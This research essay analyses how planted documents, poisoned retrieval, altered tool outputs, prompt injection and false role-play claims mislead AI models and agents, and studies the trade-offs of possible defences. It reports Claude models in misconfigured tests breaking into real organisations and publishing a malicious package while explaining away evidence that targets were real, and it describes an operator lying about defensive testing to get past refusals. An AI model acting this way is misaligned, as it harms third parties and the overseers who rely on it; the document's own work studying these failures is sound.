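Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how long she has to return a jacket. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program called a retriever picks the few passages from the shop's documents that best match her question, and the model receives them together with the question.

Retrieved passages may contradict what the model learned in training. The model may have learned from old web pages that the shop allows 30 days, while a retrieved passage gives 14. The shop added retrieval so that the model would answer 14, because policies change after training ends. But a model that accepts 14 days from a genuine passage will probably also accept 90 days from a forged one that reads like the shop's other documents.

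A careful reader would consider how likely a fact is to have changed before accepting a passage that contradicts it. Shops often revise their returns policies, but the first person on the Moon stays the same, so a passage naming someone else should need much stronger support. However, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that models readily accepted a coherent passage that contradicted what they had learned. The models tended to keep their learned answer when the input also contained evidence for it. A planted claim should therefore work best where the model has learned little about the subject and nothing else in its input contradicts the claim.

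Zhan and colleagues, who introduced the Grounding Paradox mentioned earlier, argue that training adds to the problem by discouraging models from disputing what they are given, much as it leads them to agree with users' mistaken opinions. They also cite evidence that agents can find inconsistencies in tool outputs when prompted to look.

### A hot dog contest that never happened

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily one new web page could change chatbots' answers. On his personal website, which had little traffic, he ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, he says that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Companies don't retrain and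 release their models that fast, so the chatbots almost certainly found the claim through search.

Germain also published a page about fictional traffic police who were good at hula hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, named two of the officers and described their routines.

Neither page had to override anything the models had learned, because nobody else had written about these contests or officers. The models could still have detected that the only source for the contest was the winner's own website. Someone who finds that page through an ordinary search can see whose it is and discount it. Germain argues that chatbot users are less likely to do so, because they rarely click through to the source.

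Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a page claiming that she had won a later contest, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his claim had more support by then because several blog posts and his own BBC article had repeated it. If he is right, the BBC article made the claim more prominent in search results even though it said the claim was false.

Germain says companies use the same method to sell things. He found AI tools repeating health information from a fake study that a company had put online, and financial advice from sponsored pages. He also recalls an unnamed study of what ChatGPT cites when someone asks for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, it cited a list on a company's own website that ranked that company first. Such a list may contain no checkable lie, but the company has an obvious reason to favor itself.

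Google and OpenAI told Germain that they were working on the problem. In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) reports that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, and cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is difficult to enforce at the source. Google's John Mueller said in an interview that the company's systems would eventually catch up with list articles written to rank well in AI search (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). Until they do, an attacker can profit from a page that may start working within a day.

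### The dispute over the Pravda network

The most disputed case involves the Pravda network, a group of almost 200 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, accused the network of flooding search engines and web crawlers with falsehoods to change what chatbots say. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming.

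NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Russian propaganda network Pravda. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. These percentages are consistent with a total of 450 answers, or three prompts per claim for each chatbot. Six of the ten chatbots repeated a false story that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network (Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*).

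Sadeghi and Blachez also write that the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 are now "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), that figure is the American Sunlight Project's estimate of how much the network published. A test of 15 claims can't show how many of those articles reached a chatbot.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result a month later. The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three covered false claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories found only on Pravda sites. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

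| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material tested | 15 false claims | 13 prompts |
| Answers | about 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |

Alyukov and colleagues found that 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of these used it to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation. The rest presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes it look more respectable than it is.

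All 34 citations came from the ten narrow prompts, and none from the three about widely debunked claims. The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for every kind of prompt.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim but flagged it as disinformation. The obscure prompts can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. Alyukov and colleagues collected 160 answers to the five NewsGuard prompts, so even if all 21 of their false answers were among those 160, the rate would be only 13%. The rest of the gap could come from NewsGuard's other prompts, the six chatbots that only NewsGuard tested, or its way of counting.

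The low averages in the second study also hide large differences between chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda sites, so it cited the network in roughly 40% of its 80 answers to the ten narrow prompts.

The other 17 false answers contained no link to a Pravda site. They might have come from other websites or from training data, and a claim learned in training leaves no citation. The citations are therefore good evidence about what chatbots find through search, but weak evidence about whether the network has influenced their training.

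NewsGuard's results have a different weakness, the lack of a comparison group. In January 2025, it tested chatbots in seven languages on ten false claims, which weren't limited to pro-Russian claims. DW reports that the chatbots repeated them in a little over a quarter of 2,100 answers. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit of false claims in the news, the rate was more than a third. Chatbots may therefore repeat the Pravda network's claims about as often as they repeat other false claims. To show that the network's flood of articles made a difference, NewsGuard would need to test similar claims that the network hadn't spread.

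The two explanations are also compatible, because anyone who invents a detailed story creates a topic with no reliable pages about it, as Germain did with his contest. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately, and Sadeghi (2025), one of NewsGuard's authors, describes propagandists exploiting gaps in online information in *AI and Data Voids*. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often this affects ordinary users. Alyukov and colleagues think it is rare, because a user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards also have to fail. Neither study can show how often this happens, since the researchers wrote the prompts themselves.

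The Pravda network's claims could also reach models through Wikipedia, which AI companies use as training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites there. The report raises the possibility that these links affect later models but doesn't demonstrate it.

### PoisonedRAG and private document collections

A company's document collection is harder to reach than the public web, but an attacker may be able to add to it through a shared wiki, a support ticket or a product review. Zhan and colleagues consider retrieval systems that accept user contributions to be among the easiest targets.

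The standard attack on such collections is PoisonedRAG, which Zou, Geng and colleagues first described in 2024. They showed that a false passage has to meet two conditions. The retriever must select it when a user asks the target question, and the model must then give the attacker's chosen answer. Leaving aside cases where the model would have given that answer anyway, the probability of success is

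P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen answer | retrieved)

If a false passage reaches the model in half of attempts and the model follows it in 40% of those, the attack succeeds 20% of the time.

A planted passage has to be retrieved and then lead the model to the false answer, and these two conditions place different demands on the text. A typical retriever converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This measures similarity in wording and meaning, not truth. A passage that closely resembles the question may be retrieved but contain no answer, while a persuasive false statement may never be retrieved if its words are unrelated to the question. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each passage from two parts. One matches the expected question, which the attacker has to guess in advance, and the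 other leads the model to the attacker's answer.

The attack succeeded about 90% of the time against models of that period, such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, when the attacker planted five false passages per question in collections of millions of texts. The size of the collection gave little protection, because a false passage only has to outrank the passages closest to the question. However, the system normally gave the model five passages per question, so the attacker's five could fill every place, and the 90% figure mostly reflects cases where the model saw no genuine passage.

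Zhan and colleagues based a newer test on this design but put the false passages directly among ten search results. Their figures therefore estimate only the second factor in the formula. When five of the ten passages were false, models released in 2025 and 2026 were wrong in 26% to 52% of the cases where they gave a verdict. This is much lower than 90%, but the models also had five other passages to read, so the difference doesn't show how far models have improved.

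*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes later attacks that relax some of PoisonedRAG's requirements. Some poisoned passages work across several questions or topics, and others take effect only when a trigger appears. Attackers can also leave the documents unchanged and reword the claim a fact-checking system will examine, so that the system searches for the wrong evidence.

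### Tools that return false results

Zhan and colleagues extend the idea from documents to everything that an agent's tools return. They call this Adversarial Environmental Injection. The attacker, whom they call a "Man-in-the-Tool", can change tool outputs but can't see or alter the agent's parameters, system prompt or internal state. If A is the agent, q the user's question and e the genuine tool outputs, the attacker looks for a change τ such that

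A(q, τ(e)) ≠ A(q, e)

The same agent answers the same question differently because its tools have returned something different. The agent can look for contradictions in what it receives, but in this setting it is assumed to have no separate source to check against. This is harder than ordinary web browsing, where an agent can usually run another search.

To test agents under these conditions, the researchers built a program called POTEMKIN that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. They ran about 11,000 tests on five models from 2024, allowing up to ten tool calls per task, then repeated two of the experiments on five newer models. Gemini 2.5 models wrote the false material, so no agent judged text that its own model had written.

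The researchers used two kinds of attack. In the Illusion, the agent checked 150 real-world claims against search results that included false passages. In the Maze, the agent reviewed the scientific literature using a real citation database of 9,878 papers, to which the researchers had added fake papers that cited one another in a loop. The agent entered the trap if it opened a fake paper.

| Model | Wrong verdicts with 5 of 10 passages false | Entered the citation trap |
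|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| *Newer models* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The verdict figures are drift rates, the measure described earlier that leaves out questions on which the agent abstained.

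The older models gave wrong verdicts 7.9% of the time with clean search results and 40.2% of the time when one passage in ten was false. Three false passages raised the rate to 55.8%, and five raised it to 57.9%. Because the first false passage caused most of the increase, an attacker does not need to control most of the results to mislead a model.

Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the older models most often, in 54.8% of cases, compared with 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and statistics and 36.9% for passages written as rumours. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust overtly persuasive text but accept claims stated plainly as fact. This fits the earlier tests in which security vocabulary and urgent language made agents more cautious.

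The researchers also report a "Punishment of Honesty", in which agents rejected 14.5% of true claims that contained cautious phrases such as "results suggest", compared with 6.8% of true claims worded confidently. This difference could easily be chance, because each model judged only about 15 true claims in each wording, and the published percentages work out to ten errors with cautious wording and five with confident wording. Llama and DeepSeek made all the extra errors, while Qwen made one more error with confident wording than with cautious wording.

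### What happened in the citation trap

Llama-3 had the lowest rate in the table, 5.6%, but it hardly used its tools. It opened a paper and followed a reference in eight of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in seven of those eight. Counting only runs that did both, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rises from 25.3% to 50.9%, and the other three models' rates are all above 95%. A low rate from a model that rarely uses its tools doesn't show that an agent would be safe in a job that requires them.

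Agents avoided crude fakes more often than convincing ones. The older models entered 55.4% of traps made from convincing papers in prestigious venues and 26.4% of traps made from papers with invented venues and obvious oddities. GPT-4o still entered about half of the crude traps.

Agents circled repeatedly through the Maze's fake papers in only 0.9% of runs, although Zhan and colleagues describe the Maze as a trap that causes infinite loops. More often, agents wasted steps on the fakes and then wrote their reviews. Once inside the trap, GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek spent between 43% and 73% of their steps on fake papers, and the length of the loop made almost no difference.

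The researchers say the Maze works regardless of what the agent believes, because it exploits how the agent follows links. But it also planted a false claim in the reviews written by GPT-4o and Qwen, which cited a nonexistent survey of a machine-learning method as an important paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often noticed that well-known papers were missing from the results and relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek also noticed gaps but kept following the fake references.

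Zhan and colleagues tried two simple defences. A prompt telling agents to scrutinise tool outputs reduced the success of planted claims from 41% to 14%, and of citation traps from 48.5% to zero. It also cut the share of tasks that agents completed with honest tools from 83% to 54%. A filter that removed unusually worded text reduced completion even more, to 48%. As with the stricter email prompts in Litvak's tests, much of the added safety came from refusing genuine material.

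### Whether resisting planted claims predicts resisting citation traps

Zhan and colleagues claim in their abstract that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other, but their main statistical test doesn't support this. They trained a simple predictor on features of the planted-claim runs, such as cautious wording, to predict which citation traps would succeed, then did the same in reverse. The two predictors had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.58. AUC is the chance of ranking a successful attack above a failed one, and guessing gives 0.5.

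These results suggest that the two attacks work for largely different reasons. The table gives weak evidence against a trade-off, in which agents that resist one attack would do worse against the other. Among the older models, leaving out Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both attacks and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. Among the newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the two lowest rates in both columns. Four or five models are too few to establish a link in either direction, and there are clear exceptions. Qwen3.5 was in the middle of its group on planted claims but entered 99% of the traps, so a developer has to test for both attacks.

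The comparison between generations also depends on whether Llama is included. Zhan and colleagues report that the average rate of wrong verdicts fell from 58.4% to 42.5%, while trap entry stayed "essentially unchanged" at 72.7%. But the older models' average for trap entry is 72.7% only without Llama. With Llama it is 59%, so the newer models did worse than the full older group. Claude's trap entry rate rose from 25.3% to 58.0% between versions, while GPT's fell from 94.6% to 51.1%. Claude's rise may mean only that the newer model follows more references, since these rates include runs in which the agent barely used its tools.

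### False claims combined with instructions

Germain's page and Zhan and colleagues' passages made false claims, which the models repeated or acted on, but contained no commands. A planted passage can also include commands for the model (a prompt injection), as the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated on several AI browsers. The company doesn't name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure.

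Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes attacks that planted text in a PDF and in a file on GitHub. The text got agents to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, and to recommend a fictitious company that supposedly made training AI a hundred times cheaper. The GitHub file contained a detailed version of the Moon story, along with instructions to follow an invented company policy and rely on the story before any outside source. Another instruction made the agent show a harmless description if the user asked for a summary of the file.

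The instructions probably helped because almost everything a model learns about the Moon landings contradicts the story. Germain needed no instructions, since nothing contradicted him. Trail of Bits doesn't report trying the story alone, so we can't tell from its tests how much the instructions added.

The combination also affects which defences can work. A filter that looks for commands might have caught the GitHub file, but not Germain's page, which contains none. Trail of Bits mainly recommends extending to AI agents the browser rule that separates one site's data from another's. This would limit which other sites an agent could contact after reading an outside page. It would prevent many data thefts, but not a false answer, because the agent can give that to the user without contacting another site.

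Trail of Bits also suggests showing users the exact text that enters the model. Anyone who read it would see the hidden instructions, but the researchers expect users to approve long documents without reading them.

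## Web pages and users that give the model a false account of its situation

A false claim about a model's own situation can change what the model is willing to do, not just what it reports. Suppose a user asks an agent to break into a company's server and copy a file. The commands are the same whether the user is a thief, the company hired the user to test its defences, or the server is a dummy built for an exercise. The break-in is a crime in the first case, ordinary paid work in the second, and harmless in the third.

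A model's input is its main source of information about who is speaking, whether the setting is real, and what an action will affect. The person who wants the action often wrote that part of the input.

### A game that exposed real credentials

In June 2026, LayerX, a browser security vendor, published an attack it calls BioShocking, after the video game BioShock, in which a brainwashed character acts on a false picture of reality. LayerX's researchers built a web page with a puzzle and asked six AI browsing tools to solve it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, so an agent began to act as if normal rules did not apply. The last step sent the agent to a private code repository where the user was already logged in. The agent copied login credentials from the repository and gave them to the page to win the game.

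LayerX ran the test in a controlled environment, and all six tools exposed the data. It reports these responses from the vendors:

| Product | Vendor | Date LayerX reported it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
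| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude plugin for Chrome | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

These are LayerX's own labels, and it quotes no vendor. It doesn't explain, for example, whether Perplexity disputed the finding or what was wrong with Anthropic's patch. Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) also reports that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of June.

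LayerX concludes that an agent convinced it is playing a game will apply the game's logic instead of its safety rules. The test doesn't establish this, because LayerX reports no comparison page that asked for the same data without a game. The page also gave the agents instructions, so the attack was partly a prompt injection, and the agents might have followed those instructions without the game. Or an agent may have kept all its safety rules but mistaken the credentials for part of the puzzle. In that case, it needed to know where the text came from, and the browser could have provided that information.

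LayerX also recommends that browsers ask the user before copying anything from a logged-in account, a limit that works whatever the model believes.

### The false identity in the GTG-1002 campaign

Users can also lie to the model about its situation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a handful of cases. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing.

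Honest security testers make the same claim, but an attacker can easily type it too, so it is weak evidence of honesty. A tester, unlike an attacker, has permission from the target's owner, and the conversation contains no independent evidence of that permission.

Anthropic describes the role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part, but the operators also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused with or without the false identity, so it's unclear how much the lie contributed. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, which didn't require anyone to disprove the operators' story.

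### Three break-ins during misconfigured tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been misled by Anthropic's own prompt, not by an attacker. The prompt said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

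The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. The table shows what each model thought its targets were, judging by its written reasoning and its answers to questions researchers asked at points in the recorded run.

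| Model | What it did | What it took the targets to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and downloaded user data | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 outside systems installed | Parts of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Other competitors' targets in a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
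| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside organisation's machine | Machines that belonged to the exercise |

Opus 4.7 correctly answered yes 89% of the time when researchers asked whether the company was real, but it also wrongly answered yes 75% of the time when they asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system.

The researchers then reran part of the attack with and without changes to the evidence. Without changes, Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference (67%), because the model already treated the company as real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

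### How far the false prompt explains the break-ins

In July, Anthropic blamed the test setup more than the models, which it argued had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulations. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

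Mythos 5 is the clearest case. Researchers showed each tool output from its run to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies hadn't read the statement that there was no internet access. A realistic output is weaker evidence of a real system for a model that has read that statement, since testers build realistic simulations on purpose.

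A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, it did so in only about 15%, even though the prompt hadn't changed and the evidence that the internet was real had been growing.

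Acknowledging the risk also did little to stop Mythos 5. The researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, at the point where it was about to commit to its plan. These signs raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued with out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of reruns with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

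The internal research model stopped on its own, and in July Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models respond better. But when researchers later reran the model from the same point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns.

The false prompt therefore started the mistake, but the models' reasoning helped to keep it going. If other agents explain away contrary evidence in the same way, an attacker's fiction can work even if it is inconsistent. The reasoning can also mislead other systems. When Anthropic later ran an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

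### Training models to act as if the consequences may be real

A model doesn't need to be sure that a situation is real to have a reason to stop. If q is the probability that the consequences are real, H the harm they would do and B the benefit of finishing the task, the action is worth taking only if

B > q × H

A false account works by lowering q, the probability the model assigns to its situation being real. In one of Anthropic's follow-up tests, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. Publishing malware to strangers to get a test answer would be indefensible at either figure. But a model that can reason its way to a lower estimate can also avoid the formula's restrictions. A firmer rule would treat seriously harmful actions as real unless something outside the conversation establishes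 otherwise.

Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on more exercises in which the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. That version averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and doubts that they were a major cause of the laziness.

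Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the package attack. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only when they stated that the environment was fake. They were right that it was fake, so the test can't show what they would have done on the real internet.

Ordinary training may also teach models to assume they are in a simulation, because during training they usually are. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application wasn't real. Anthropic suspects such training could bias models towards this conclusion whenever they are uncertain.

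How much a rule about real consequences interferes with fiction depends on whether the model can affect anything outside the story. The rule shouldn't stop a model from writing a bank robbery for a novelist, because writing the scene doesn't move any money. It would interfere more with games that an agent plays through a browser, where spending game coins can look like making a payment.

When a cautious model refuses to attack a dummy server, testers may miss a dangerous ability. But if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks a situation is real, tests of its conduct become a better guide to how it will act in use.

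A more suspicious model would probably hurt security workers most, because their requests resemble an attacker's. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, the filters on its released models, triggered within the first 7,000 tokens when run on the incident transcripts, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Anthropic leaves these filters out of its cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much. A model trained to be equally suspicious would refuse many honest testers along with the GTG-1002 operators.

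### Supplying verified facts through a protected channel

Developers could instead give the model facts through a channel that neither the user nor a web page can write to. The software running the agent might supply the account holder's identity, the source of a text, or proof that a target's owner had agreed to a security test. In the BioShocking test, the browser could have labelled the credentials as coming from the user's private account. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators could not have supplied genuine proof of permission from their targets.

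Anthropic's reruns suggest that models would often act on such facts, since the explicit statement about the live host and the operator's note both changed what the models did. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The software would therefore probably have to repeat the relevant fact before each risky action.

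The channel also has to be hard to imitate, or an attacker could copy its format, as in the forged email records described earlier.

A channel may carry a false statement even if no attacker can reach it. In the July incidents, Anthropic knew who was running the tests and wrote the prompt itself, but nobody had checked whether the prompt's statement about the network was true. Verifying a user's identity therefore doesn't establish that the model has been given a correct description of its environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to check the network isolation before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, and it gives the model no reason to conclude that a working internet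 connection must be fake.

If every real session carried a certificate verifying that it was real, a model could easily recognise a test by the missing certificate, and might behave well only when it did. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and recommended deeper investigation of models' ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a measure of how well its simulated audits pass for real use. Such certificates would make those audits easier to tell apart from real use.

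Testers could copy the certificate, but that would make it weaker evidence that a session is real. If all real sessions and a share t of tests carry it, its likelihood ratio in favour of a real session is 1/t. The certificate therefore multiplies the odds that a session is real by ten if a tenth of tests carry it, and leaves them unchanged if all tests do.

Certifying only simulations would avoid some of this. Testers could certify sealed exercises that measure dangerous abilities and leave tests of conduct uncertified, as ordinary use would be. The model would treat anything without a certificate as real. The certificate would have to come from software that had checked that the exercise was sealed, and attackers would have a strong reason to steal or forge one.

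For security work, the main burden is proving permission. A large firm can document its identity and its clients' consent more easily than an independent researcher or a student. Checking identity alone is also weak protection, because an employee of a genuine security firm can attack a company that never hired the firm, and a state-sponsored group could steal a verified account. Consent from the target's owner is better evidence, but checking it for every target would slow honest testers down. Such checks might also miss an attack split into tasks that don't name the target, such as writing one piece of code.

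Most fiction needs no verification, because a false premise does no damage in a story that can't affect anything outside itself. A product that demanded proof of identity before writing about crime would mainly hurt authors who want to stay anonymous. But if the browser confirmed that a game had no access to the user's accounts, an agent could follow the game's rules, however strange, without putting the user's passwords at risk.

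## Agents that act on messages they have rated untrustworthy

An agent's doubts about a message protect its user only if they change what the agent does. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 often wrote that its target might be real but carried on. Tan and colleagues scored detection and compliance separately in AgentPhishing because an agent can do one without the other. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between trust and action in *Beyond Belief* by asking models how far they trusted a false message, then asking them to act on it.

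### Ratings and actions on the same false notices

The test used 196 false notices from fictional organisations. Of these, 79 asked for login details or payments, and 117 gave false practical information, such as a changed date, place or procedure. Kanaan and colleagues call the second group "logistics". They paired each false notice with a harmless one from the same organisation so they could also count the valid tasks a model completed.

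In each trial, the model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asked for a specific action, such as submitting a form with an account number and a one-time code. The model had simulated tools for submitting forms, making payments, sending messages and adding calendar events. Kanaan and colleagues counted an action as harmful only if the model issued a complete tool call containing the damaging details.

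The table shows how often each model took the harmful action.

| Model | No rating requested | Rating requested first | Only notices it rated 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

The five models therefore acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Gemini had the lowest rate. The other four are small open models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

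A rating of 3 might express only mild doubt, but the models often acted on messages they rated lower, too. Kanaan and colleagues added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam to 395 notices. The average rating fell by 0.96 points, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. The models still acted on 64.6% of the altered notices that they rated 1 or 2.

The kind of action made a larger difference. Gemini refused every request for login details or payments but carried out 48% of the logistics requests, even though it gave those notices an average rating of 1.7. The four open models carried out 93% to 99% of the logistics requests. Models have probably been trained more to protect passwords and money than to check dates.

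Logistics notices are also harder to judge, since a real university may close for two weeks and the model can't check whether the one in the notice has. Kanaan and colleagues didn't record whether a model warned the user as it acted, and a calendar entry with a warning would do less harm than one without.

The gap also appeared with 204 archived attacks, made up of 104 claims from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages. The open models acted on 65% to 99% of the attacks they rated 3 or lower. Gemini acted on 40% of the fact-checked claims it rated untrustworthy, but only 4% of such text messages.

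### Why asking for a rating changes the behaviour

Harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when Kanaan and colleagues left out the rating question but kept the notice, request and tools the same. A model computes each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. If it has already given a rating of 2, refusing is more consistent with that answer than paying. Without the question, the conversation contains no such judgement. Reminding the models of their ratings cut harmful actions by a further 16 points, which fits this explanation.

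The 27% to 99% range therefore describes agents that someone has just asked to rate a message. Users rarely ask for a rating, so the table's first column better reflects ordinary use. Leaving out the question raised harmful actions most where the stakes were highest, by 27 points for login details and payments compared with 7 points for logistics.

Questioning the agent just before it acts has a smaller effect. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which every page was truthful but the requested action would hurt someone. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa booking, one page describes a hot tub at 40 °C, and another says the guest is pregnant and should avoid water that hot. When they asked a DeepSeek model just before the final click whether it should go ahead, harmful bookings fell by 5.3 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and 11.5 points with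 it.

Researchers can ask an agent whether a site is a scam in a separate conversation, so that the question doesn't influence what it does during the task. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) did this with 363 rebuilt scam websites and six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. While doing ordinary tasks such as shopping or booking a rental, the agents took the harmful final step on 11% to 35% of the sites, depending on the model. When asked directly, they identified as scams 95% of the sites that had deceived them. This doesn't prove that they had the same doubts during the task, but in 45% of the runs where an agent was deceived, it had named a specific risk before going ahead.

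### How much the user's request explains

The models in *Beyond Belief* may simply have been obeying their users, who had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Kanaan and colleagues tested this possibility with 391 attacks in which the user forwarded the message, listed the details a tool call would need, and asked the model to handle the message as it thought best.

Without the direct request, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and the rate of harmful action on messages rated 3 or lower fell from 67% to 27%. The request accounts for roughly half of the compliance on average. It accounts for nearly all of Gemini's, which fell from 28% to 1%, but Llama still acted on 60% of the attacks and Qwen on 65%. The models also carried out fewer valid tasks, by a similar proportion, so they had become less active in general and not necessarily better at spotting lies.

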